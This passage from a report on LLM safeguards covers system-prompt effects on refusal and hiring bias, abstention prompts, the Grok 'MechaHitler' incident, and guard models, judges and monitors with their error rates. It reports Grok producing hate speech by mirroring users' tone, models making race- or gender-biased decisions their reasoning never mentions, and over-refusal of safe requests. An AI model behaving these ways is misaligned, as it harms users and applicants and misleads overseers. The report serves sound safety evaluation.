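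Whether this is a good trade depends on how many requests are unsafe. If 100 out of 10,000 are unsafe, the lower criterion stops about 7 more of them and blocks about 265 more safe ones. In ordinary use it would probably block fewer extra safe requests, because many of the safe requests in the test sound dangerous.

Discriminability changed much less. Its average ranged from 2.25 for the Evidence prompts to 2.46 for the Answer prompts, and most differences between families were not significant. Even this range may exaggerate the effect, because the analysis counts only outright refusals. If a Clarify prompt leads a model to answer a dangerous request with a question, the response counts as a miss even though it gave no dangerous help.

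More detailed instructions didn't help models tell requests apart either. The criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit prompts and 0.363 with explicit prompts that included a rule for doubtful cases. Discriminability was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 respectively, with no significant difference. Instructions therefore mainly change how willing a model is to refuse.

Discriminability (d') depends far more on the choice of model than on the safety instructions. On the same 850 requests, d' was 1.79 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. If both models refused 4 percent of safe requests, Llama would refuse about 52 percent of the unsafe ones and Gemma about 90 percent.

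The evidence is weaker for the frontier models. Only 20 of the 28 requests shared by all the models were safe, so always refusing one safe request adds 5 percentage points to a model's false-alarm rate, which is more than the difference in the table above. The general pattern still held when the researchers repeated the analysis on those 28 requests for all 13 models. Another weakness is that the LLM judge, a small Llama model, labelled each answer without access to the request. A human rater agreed with the final labels for 72 of 105 answers. Agreement was better on refusals, where the automated label matched 18 of the rater's 21.

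These statistics compare instructions with one another rather than with an empty system prompt. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, made that comparison for eight open models. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. These are some of the results with and without the standard safety prompt for Llama 2:

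| | Harmful questions answered, without → with | Harmless questions refused, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Orca-2 | 54% → 2% | 0% → 4% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 21% → 5% | 1% → 8% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0% → 0% | 4% → 21% |

Vicuna fits the signal-detection account closely, with its d' staying near 3.1 while its criterion drops from 0.76 to −0.12. For Orca-2, which had refused too little, the extra caution did more good than harm. Llama 2 Chat had extensive safety training and already refused every harmful question, so the prompt only added false refusals.

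Zheng and colleagues also looked at the models' hidden states after the last token of each question. Harmful and harmless questions already occupied different regions without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both groups in a similar direction, towards refusal, without noticeably increasing the separation between them. The researchers then trained a string of numbers to replace the words of the prompt and push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. On one public test, this cut the share of harmful questions answered from 10.3 to 1.4 percent. A trained prompt can therefore work better than ordinary wording, but a company would need access to the model's internals to train one.

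### Telling a model to ignore a name

Under rules against bias, the assistant still has to judge the applicant rather than refuse, but without using part of what it has read.

Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points with realistic hiring prompts. They tested four such instructions: a short reminder of discrimination law, a long warning about legal consequences, a direction to look for hidden assumptions, and a set of principles for fair hiring. In a plain hiring test, four open models given these instructions had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. When the prompt also included Meta's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for one of them, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

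Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap that Meta's description had caused, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity might explain the direction of the bias, but deleting that language left the gaps about the same size.

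The main comparisons show that a rule can work in a simple test and still leave a large gap when the prompt resembles one an employer might use. They all included one of the four rules, so they don't show how large the gaps would have been without any.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the model's hidden states instead. They averaged these states over texts about White and Black applicants, and the difference between the averages gave a direction u that represents race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model reads an application, the software moves each hidden state v to a neutral midpoint b along that direction:

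v' = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along u. If that position is 5 and the midpoint is 2, the software subtracts 3 units of u from v. This adjustment kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

A company without access to a model's hidden states can still remove names from résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* compared removing the name with adding an instruction in Japanese to the prompt. The researchers converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and made 24 versions of each, 12 with male names and 12 with female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored every version from 1 to 10 for two jobs. A female name raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points.

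The instruction told the models to disregard the name and gender completely and to judge only the skills, experience and achievements in the résumé. It reduced the advantage by an estimated 0.02 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is a reduction of 0.07 points, so more than half of the advantage probably remained. The study tried only one wording, and another might have worked better.

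Replacing the names with a placeholder reduced the female advantage from 0.139 points, in the model used for this comparison, to 0.004. The design guaranteed a result close to zero, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. In real CVs, removing the name leaves other clues to gender in place. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the researchers had to leave that model out of the comparison.

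An instruction may even create a gender gap. Gerszberg and colleagues tested a line about upholding the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion through fair and unbiased evaluation, using résumés that stated the applicant's pronouns. Without the line, GPT-3.5's hiring decisions showed no significant difference by gender (p = 0.26). With it, the difference was highly significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸⁷). GPT-4 moved slightly in the other direction. A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a gap rather than its size, so these figures don't show how many applicants the line affected.

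Asking the models for reasons didn't reliably reduce bias either, but it made them 15 to 26 percent less likely to hire candidates overall, depending on how the résumé signalled gender. All the models in this study date from 2023 or early 2024, so it is weaker evidence about current models than the Japanese experiment is.

### Stating a reward for "I don't know"

An instruction can encourage a model to abstain, though it can't supply facts the model never learned. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that states a payoff for each outcome: 1 point for a correct answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asks for a confidence score and lists five principles, such as always telling the truth. The points appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model.

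If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is q − (1 − q). This exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining when q is above 0.7, so a model that maximized its expected score would abstain when its confidence is below 70 percent.

The main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld an error or a correct answer. They compared I-CALM with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain:

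| Model and instruction | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, none | 97% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, plain | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, none | 99.9% | 44% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain | 70% | 33% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 96% | 68% | 0.3% |
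| Llama 3 8B, plain | 0.2% | 12% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 20% |

The last column is a share of the questions the model would have answered correctly. For every 100 questions, I-CALM prevented about 32 wrong answers from GPT-5 mini, but also 9 correct ones. The plain instruction prevented about 45 wrong answers and 23 correct ones.

Zong and colleagues consider the plain instruction too cautious. They are clearly right about Llama, which stopped answering almost entirely. For GPT-5 mini, it depends on how harmful an error is. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one earns, the plain instruction and I-CALM both score about 16 points per 100 questions, compared with −6 for no instruction. If a wrong answer loses three times as many, the plain instruction scores about 3 and I-CALM about −24.

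The formula for d' can also show whether an instruction helps a model choose when to abstain. In this case, a hit is an abstention where the best guess would be wrong, and a false alarm is one where it would be right. The researchers' rates for GPT-5 mini give:

| Instruction | Wrong guesses withheld | Correct guesses withheld | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "I don't know" | 88% | 53% | 1.1 |
| Payoffs of 1, −1 and 0.4, without the principles | 48% | 10% | 1.2 |
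| The same, but −100 for a wrong answer | 47% | 9% | 1.3 |
| The same, but 40 for abstaining | 78% | 32% | 1.2 |
| Full I-CALM | 64% | 19% | 1.2 |

The instructions changed how often GPT-5 mini abstained but barely changed its ability to identify its own errors. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern for refusals. Gemini is a partial exception, since its d' rose from 0.9 with the plain instruction to 1.2 with I-CALM. Better wording does seem to help some models choose which questions to abstain on.

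GPT-5 mini's decisions to abstain also didn't match the arithmetic of the payoffs. With a 100-point penalty for a wrong answer, it should have answered only when its confidence was above 99 percent, yet it abstained about as often as before. When abstaining earned 40 points and an answer earned at most 1, it should never have answered, but it still gave two-thirds of the correct answers it could give. The payoffs seem to work more as a hint that abstaining is acceptable than as numbers to calculate with. Kalai and colleagues similarly found that larger models kept guessing despite a stated penalty.

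I-CALM balanced catching errors and keeping correct answers better than simpler versions of the same prompt in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set. Each question had one short, checkable answer. A CV summary contains a dozen claims, and the assistant would have to decide about each separately.

### Instructions that made Grok worse

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update containing outdated code, which added old instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours and made the chatbot susceptible to extremist views in users' posts. xAI said the problem was independent of the underlying language model.

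In the statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI said it ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

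None of these lines is an instruction to be hateful, and in a friendly discussion they might have led to a cheeky reply at worst. But in a thread that already contained hate speech, matching the tone made more hate speech likely. xAI described this effect in its statement, saying that the lines led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown and to set aside its core values in order to be engaging.

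The episode is an imperfect example of intrinsic risk, because some users probably provoked Grok on purpose. xAI disabled it on X because of what the company called increased abusive usage. The explanation comes from xAI, the company responsible, which gave no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. Still, it fits how instructions work, since a line about style applies to every conversation, including those its author didn't anticipate.

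xAI had also been changing Grok's instructions deliberately. Fortune (2025) reported that a new system prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. According to The Decoder, tests by the New York Times found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. On abortion and discrimination, Grok still leaned left. The instructions had a large effect on some subjects and little on others, even though xAI controlled both the model and the prompt.

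A few days later, xAI found that Grok 4 searched the internet when asked for its surname, and that the search could turn up the "MechaHitler" meme. The company adjusted the prompts to stop this (Willison, 2025).

### Whether newer models follow instructions better

Many of these experiments used old models. Newer ones plausibly follow instructions more closely, at least for rules about things that are plain in the text, such as a courteous tone or the words "not stated" for a missing licence. None of the experiments with rules against bias or hallucination includes a model released in the second half of 2026, so current models may well do better than the figures above.

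Results for newer models so far give the argument only limited support. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's test, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, both from 2026, told safe requests from unsafe ones better than the older Llama and Qwen models did. But the models themselves had improved, and the system prompts still mainly changed how readily they refused. Newer training doesn't always help. In Kini and colleagues' experiment, the rule against toxic content had almost no effect after further training on written reasoning.

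Bias is harder to correct with an instruction, because even a model that generally follows instructions may remain biased. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, still favoured female names after the Japanese instruction to ignore them. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either. If the name affects a decision without appearing in the reasoning, a model may treat the instruction as already satisfied.

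Careless instructions also become more dangerous when a model follows its prompt more closely. Grok's bad outputs came partly from following its prompt's instructions about tone. A company that switches to a model that follows instructions more closely therefore has to retest its whole system prompt, including the lines unrelated to safety.

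## What checks on finished output can catch

A careless line in a system prompt can weaken the safety rules next to it, as xAI found with Grok. A post-hoc check is a separate program that tests the answer itself, so a line like that can't switch it off. There are five main kinds:

| Kind of check | What it reads | How it decides | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and pattern rules | The answer | Whether a listed word or pattern occurs | Flags a quotation, passes polite abuse |
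| Trained classifier | The answer, often with the request | Whether its score reaches a threshold | Reacts to the topic instead of the content |
| LLM judge | The answer, the request and a written criterion | A general-purpose model's verdict | Applies a different idea of harm from the one in the criterion |
| Comparison with a source | The answer and the documents behind it | Whether the documents support each claim | Passes a false claim that the source also makes |
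| Agreement among repeated answers | Several answers to one request | Whether they mean the same | Passes an error that the model repeats |

### Word and pattern rules

A rule can block any letter that contains a word from a list of insults. It takes very little computation, and anyone can find out why a letter was blocked. But the same word can be harmless in another context. *EGS* (2026), a safety framework for educational chatbots, ranked words and phrases by risk, and "hate speech" ranked high. Pupils also use that phrase in reasonable questions, such as how hate speech differs from free speech. *EGS* removed or down-weighted such terms, leaving a list of 350.

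A shorter blocklist lets more harmful text through. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, both missed hateful messages and blocked harmless ones. AutoMod caught only 22 percent of hateful messages overall and did worst on implicit hate. On one dataset, nearly 73 percent of the harmless messages it blocked contained profanity.

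### Guard models

A classifier such as Perspective or Detoxify is trained on labelled examples instead of relying on a list. A guard model, such as Llama Guard, is a classifier built from a language model.

Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, describe a family of guard models from IBM. To check an answer, the software does the following:

1. It puts the request, the answer and the definition of one risk into a template that asks whether the risk is present, "Yes" or "No".
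2. It adds up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" among the guard's 20 most likely first tokens, and does the same for "No".
3. It converts the two sums into a probability of risk and compares this with a threshold that the deployer has chosen.

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, use a simpler version with one token for each verdict:

P(unsafe) = e^(logit of "unsafe") / (e^(logit of "safe") + e^(logit of "unsafe"))

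If the logit of "unsafe" is 0.5 lower than that of "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.38. The answer passes with a threshold of 0.5 and fails with one of 0.3. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also flags more harmless ones.

HaloGuard 2.0, a guard from November 2026, checks an answer while the model is still writing it, calculating a probability of harm after every token (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026, *HaloGuard 2.0*). It stops the answer when one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. By then the user may already have read the start of the harmful passage, so the developers advise holding back a few tokens where that would be unacceptable.

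The developers tested an early version on 332 pairs, each containing a safe and a harmful answer to the same request. It got only 13.9 percent of the pairs right. It flagged both answers in 45.8 percent of pairs and neither in 40.4 percent, which suggests that it was mostly judging the requests instead of the answers. The developers then trained a copy on 106,043 more answers, including matched safe and harmful ones, and averaged its weights with those of the original. The average F1 score on six tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

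F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful answers that the guard catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the scores that the developers of OpenGuardrails and HaloGuard report for four tests of answers, with two older guards for comparison:

| | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
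| Llama Guard 3 8B (2024) | 45.2 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (2025) | 70.5 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 78.9 |
| OpenGuardrails (2025) | 95.4 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 85.8 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (2026) | 81.7 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 71.9 |

Lenin and colleagues call HaloGuard the best model on SafeRLHF, but their comparison leaves out OpenGuardrails, which scores higher than HaloGuard on all four tests. However, HaloGuard is much smaller and must classify an answer before it is complete.

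Both sets of scores may be too favourable. HaloGuard's developers used its errors on these tests to design the additional training data, although they kept the test answers out of that data. OpenGuardrails beats Qwen3Guard by 25 points on SafeRLHF and by at most 7 on the others, so it may have learned SafeRLHF's way of labelling. The labels are also imperfect. When HaloGuard's developers reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, they attributed 19.4 percent to wrong labels and 18.1 percent to a different view of what counts as harmful.

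For the recruiting company, that view matters more than a few points of F1. HaloGuard's policy treats a rude answer, even one containing slurs, as safe if it gives no harmful help. The guard could therefore pass every insulting letter and still work as its developers intended. Granite Guardian has categories for profanity and social bias, and deployers can also write their own definitions, such as "the letter demeans the applicant". IBM advises testing such definitions before relying on them.

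### What an AUC of 0.871 means

Padhi and colleagues report an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.871 for the larger Granite Guardian model on harmful content, and 0.854 on answers that their source doesn't support. For harmful content, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

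For example, suppose a guard gives two insulting letters scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three polite letters scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an insulting letter with a polite one. The insulting letter has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

This number measures ranking over all thresholds, but a deployer uses only one. Padhi and colleagues warn that AUC can mislead when false alarms have to be rare, and their own results illustrate this:

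| | AUC | Caught at 10% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 67.6% | 29.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 64.8% | 32.0% | 3.3% |

Granite Guardian has the higher AUC, but a company that can tolerate false alarms on 1 percent of harmless texts would catch slightly more harmful ones with Llama Guard. The figures cover harmful user requests as well as harmful answers, so neither row shows how well the model checks output alone.

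Some guards give the deployer little choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons before it gives a verdict and found that 99.8 percent of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1 percent, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

AUC also doesn't indicate what share of alarms will be correct, because it doesn't depend on how common harmful answers are. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this with two simulated datasets, one with 50 percent positive cases and the other with 1 percent. The AUC was identical for both, but average precision, which does depend on how common positive cases are, was much lower for the second.

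### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service produces a million answers a day, of which 0.1 percent are toxic. Its filter catches 95 percent of the toxic answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are correct, or about 9 percent. The filter is right about 99 percent of harmless answers, but there are 999 times as many of them as toxic ones. If b is the share of answers that are toxic (the base rate), r the share of toxic answers caught and f the share of harmless answers flagged, then:

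Precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

With the same filter, precision would be 49 percent if 1 percent of answers were toxic, and about 1 percent if only 0.01 percent were. Better post-training therefore makes the filter's alarms less reliable, because it makes toxic answers rarer. If 0.1 percent of answers were toxic, the filter would have to flag fewer than one harmless answer in a thousand for half its alarms to be correct.

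The example assumes a filter that performs better than Granite Guardian did on benchmarks. If its benchmark results carried over, Granite Guardian would catch 290 of the 1,000 toxic answers with false alarms at 1 percent, and fewer than 3 percent of its alarms would be correct. But benchmarks contain many harmless texts that look harmful. In tests for *Exstill* (2026), four guards wrongly flagged between 9.8 and 29.2 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Ordinary letters to applicants should cause far fewer false alarms, but a company can find out how many only by running the guard on its own letters.

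A precision of 9 percent may still be acceptable, depending on how many answers are flagged and what happens to them. If the service blocks every flagged answer, it wrongly withholds 9,990 answers a day. If people review the flagged answers instead, at one minute each, the review takes 182 hours a day, the work of 23 full-time reviewers. The recruiting company has far fewer texts to review. If five of its 5,000 letters are insulting, the same filter would catch nearly all of them and flag about 50 others, and a recruiter can reread those in an hour.

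### LLM judges

A guard model is trained for one job, whereas an LLM judge is usually a general-purpose model given a written question, such as "Does this letter demean the applicant?" The company can change the question without collecting examples or training anything.

Language models used as judges can detect some of the politely worded prejudice that word lists miss. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had several models classify ToxiGen's statements about minority groups. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct missed none of the toxic statements and wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of the non-toxic ones. One version of Phi-3-mini also missed none, but it wrongly flagged 30.5 percent. ToxiGen has been public since 2022, so the models' training data may have included some of it.

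Results also vary with the judge's prompt and rating scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 240 designs for rating sentiment or toxicity, and 67 percent produced ratings that differed significantly from people's. The judges were still mostly preferable to Detoxify and Perspective, which underrated toxicity even more than the judges did.

A model used as a judge doesn't always apply the criterion it is given. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes applied broad ideas of safety instead and blocked texts that the criterion allowed. Offensive words explain only part of this over-blocking, since *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found no offensive term in about half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently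 Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that judges were more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on faulty financial advice.

### Comparing the answer with its source

A groundedness check can find an invented forklift licence by comparing the summary with the CV. Granite Guardian does this for the answer as a whole. MiniCheck, another model in IBM's comparison, splits the answer into single claims, scores each against the source and combines the scores. For example, it splits "Ms Tan drove vans for four years and holds a forklift licence" into two claims, and only the claim about the licence fails.

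On nine public tests, MiniCheck had an average AUC of 0.873 and Granite Guardian 0.854. Granite Guardian's results ranged from 0.719 to 0.946, so its average is a poor guide to its performance on any one task.

A detector's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers obtain the hallucinations for the test. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 99.6 percent on hallucinations that a model had written on request, but only 66 to 69 percent on naturally occurring ones. A plain LLM judge was competitive with the trained detectors on the natural errors. Invented errors apparently have a recognisable style that real ones lack, so a company that tests its check by inserting false licences into summaries may overestimate how well the check works.

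*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) stresses that a check of this kind tests whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so it will pass a false degree copied from the CV.

### Agreement among repeated answers

When there is no source, software can ask the model the same question several times. A model that is guessing will often give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes two standard methods. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of a main answer with several further answers and gives it a higher score if they don't support it. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

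H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pᵢ is the share of probability in group i. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H = 0. If they split five, three and two among three meanings, H is about 1.03. The check flags an answer when H exceeds a threshold.

The method fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 15 more times and separated the errors that never changed from those that did. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 on changing errors and 0.46 on constant ones, slightly worse than chance. This is almost true by definition, since the answers don't vary when an error is constant. More importantly, larger models made far fewer changing errors but about as many constant ones, so this check can't detect a larger share of their errors.

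Step-by-step reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model on five tests with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so users were still better off with it, but agreement between answers became weaker evidence that they were right.

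A second model can help catch errors, because different models often make different ones. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B kept repeating an error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of them.

### What happens after a failed check

The simplest response to a flagged answer is to block it. This is safe if the check is right, but every false alarm withholds an acceptable answer from the user.

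The software can also rewrite the answer. In Zhang, Jiang and Zou's three-step chain, a word list picks out suspicious sentences, the model judges whether each one is toxic, and it then rewrites those that are. They built this chain to produce training data, but a company could use the same steps on its letters. The word list misses demeaning sentences that contain none of its words, so the model never judges them. Rewriting can also remove too much. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore considers both whether the source supports the repaired answer and how much of the original it retains.

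Another option is to ask the model again, as Guardrails AI does with its corrective prompt. Suppose 100 of 1,000 CV summaries contain an invented qualification, and the check catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 45 good ones. It passes 875 summaries, 20 of them bad. If the assistant rewrites the other 125 until they pass, and the error rates stay the same, the company gets all 1,000 summaries, about 23 of them bad. But a CV that led to an invention once is probably more likely to do so again. A prompt that points out the unsupported claim should work better than a simple repeat. The software must also limit the number of attempts.

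A person can then decide what to do with flagged output. Human review is slow and expensive, so it suits cases where a mistake would have serious consequences and few outputs are flagged.

### What the recruiting company can check

The company can have an LLM judge or a suitable guard model check every letter before it goes out. Either has a good chance of catching the letter that calls an applicant lazy, which a list of swear words would probably miss. To catch the invented licence, the company should use a groundedness check that compares the summary with the CV.

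The unfair shortlist would pass all of these checks. Granite Guardian's social-bias category covers prejudiced text, so it might catch a letter claiming that women seldom cope with night shifts. Even in text, bias can be hard to recognise. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) notes that it sometimes takes the form of a seemingly harmless joke.

To find unfairness in the shortlist, the company has to audit the whole system, using a log of many decisions to compare how the assistant treated different groups. The company needs to record each applicant's sex for the audit, but should keep that record separate from what the assistant reads. It should also compare applicants for the same job, since a difference between the totals may only mean that men and women applied for different jobs.

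A small audit can easily miss a real gap. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between selection rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, the company needs about this many applicants in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 50 and 35 percent, n is about 170, which one popular vacancy might provide. For rates of 50 and 44 percent, n is about 1,100, and the company may have to wait months for that many comparable applications. In the meantime, it can rerun its matched pairs of invented résumés whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

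Audits can also estimate how much the other checks miss. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) had a language model label conversations among programmers and sent the doubtful labels to people. The researchers then checked a random sample of the rest. Among 4,800 conversations labelled non-toxic, they found four toxic ones.

Rarer misses take a larger sample to detect. In the example of a million answers a day, the filter passes 989,060 answers, 50 of them toxic. A random sample of 5,000 passed answers would contain no toxic ones on nearly four days out of five. Finding none would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the filter misses no more than about 600 a day.

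A failed audit also requires a different response from a failed check on one letter. The company can remove names from the CVs, change the prompt or switch to another model, and then repeat the audit. The only remedy for the applicants it has already rejected is to have somebody read their applications again.

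## The argument that one safeguard is not enough

None of the instructions and checks described so far stops every harmful answer. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, put it bluntly: "No single defense is sufficient." The developers of the guard model *UniGuard* (2026) likewise advise using it only as one part of a larger system. The case for this advice rests on four premises:

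1. Every learned safeguard misses some harmful outputs.
2. Making a safeguard stricter raises false refusals.
3. No single point in the system reveals bias, toxicity and hallucination.
4. At large scale, even a small miss rate means many harmed people.

If all four are true, one safeguard is not enough where both harm and needless refusal matter. A learned safeguard, such as a guard model or a model that follows a system prompt, gets its behaviour from training rather than from a rule that a programmer has written out in full.

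### Does every safeguard miss something?

The argument that one safeguard is not enough rests on the premise that every safeguard misses some harmful answers. The evidence for this is strong for safeguards that let most harmless answers through. The premise doesn't hold for every possible safeguard, since a filter that blocks every answer misses nothing.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on answers from four small language models, two of them altered to refuse less. The guard with the best balance of errors missed 10.6 percent of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 14.8 percent of the safe ones. Many of the requests were disguised, so answers to ordinary requests are probably easier to judge.

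Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) used more natural material in *HalluPeer*, collecting 1,161 real reviews of scientific papers. Twenty of the reviews contained a claim that the reviewed paper didn't support. Some of these errors may be the reviewers' own rather than a model's, but the detector's task is the same.

| Detector | Faulty reviews caught | Sound reviews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 of 20 | 33.0% |
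| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 20 | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained further for this task | 20 of 20 | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 20 | 0.3% |

Two detectors each caught all 20 faulty reviews, but 20 cases are too few to show that either detector would be enough on its own. A detector that misses one faulty review in ten would still catch all 20 about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Both detectors also flagged more than a fifth of the sound reviews.

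Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 theoretical argument that language models can't eliminate hallucination, which would also apply to a filter built from a language model.

### What a stricter threshold costs

For a single guard with an adjustable threshold, the second premise follows almost from logic alone, because a stricter threshold flags everything the old one did and usually more. How much false refusals rise depends on how much the scores of good and bad answers overlap.

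*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) gives enough detail to work this out for a hallucination detector, which scores a model's answers from its hidden states. Wrong answers tend to score lower. The scores roughly follow two bell curves, with a mean of 0.0255 for correct answers and −0.0084 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of about 0.048 for both. If the software flags every score below t, then:

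Share flagged = Φ((t − mean) / standard deviation)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With t = 0, the detector flags 57 percent of wrong answers and 30 percent of correct ones. Catching 90 percent of the wrong answers would require raising t to about 0.054, and the detector would then flag 72 percent of the correct ones.

That detector is weak. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested a better one, a guard model, before and after further training. The researchers set the guard's threshold to give a fixed rate of false alarms on ordinary chats, then counted how many harmful requests it caught out of 105 that the main model had answered. They also tested it on XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are safe.

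| False alarms on ordinary chats | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard: harmful requests caught | 0% | 24% | 68% |
| Original guard: safe XSTest prompts flagged | 0.0% | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| Retrained guard: harmful requests caught | 47% | 89% | 98% |
| Retrained guard: safe XSTest prompts flagged | 0.3% | 9.4% | 46.1% |

Each guard shows the expected trade-off from left to right. Retraining the guard allowed it to catch many more harmful requests at the same rate of false alarms on ordinary chats, but it also wrongly flagged more harmless questions that sound harmful. A second retraining method caught nearly as many harmful requests and roughly halved the false alarms on those harmless questions.

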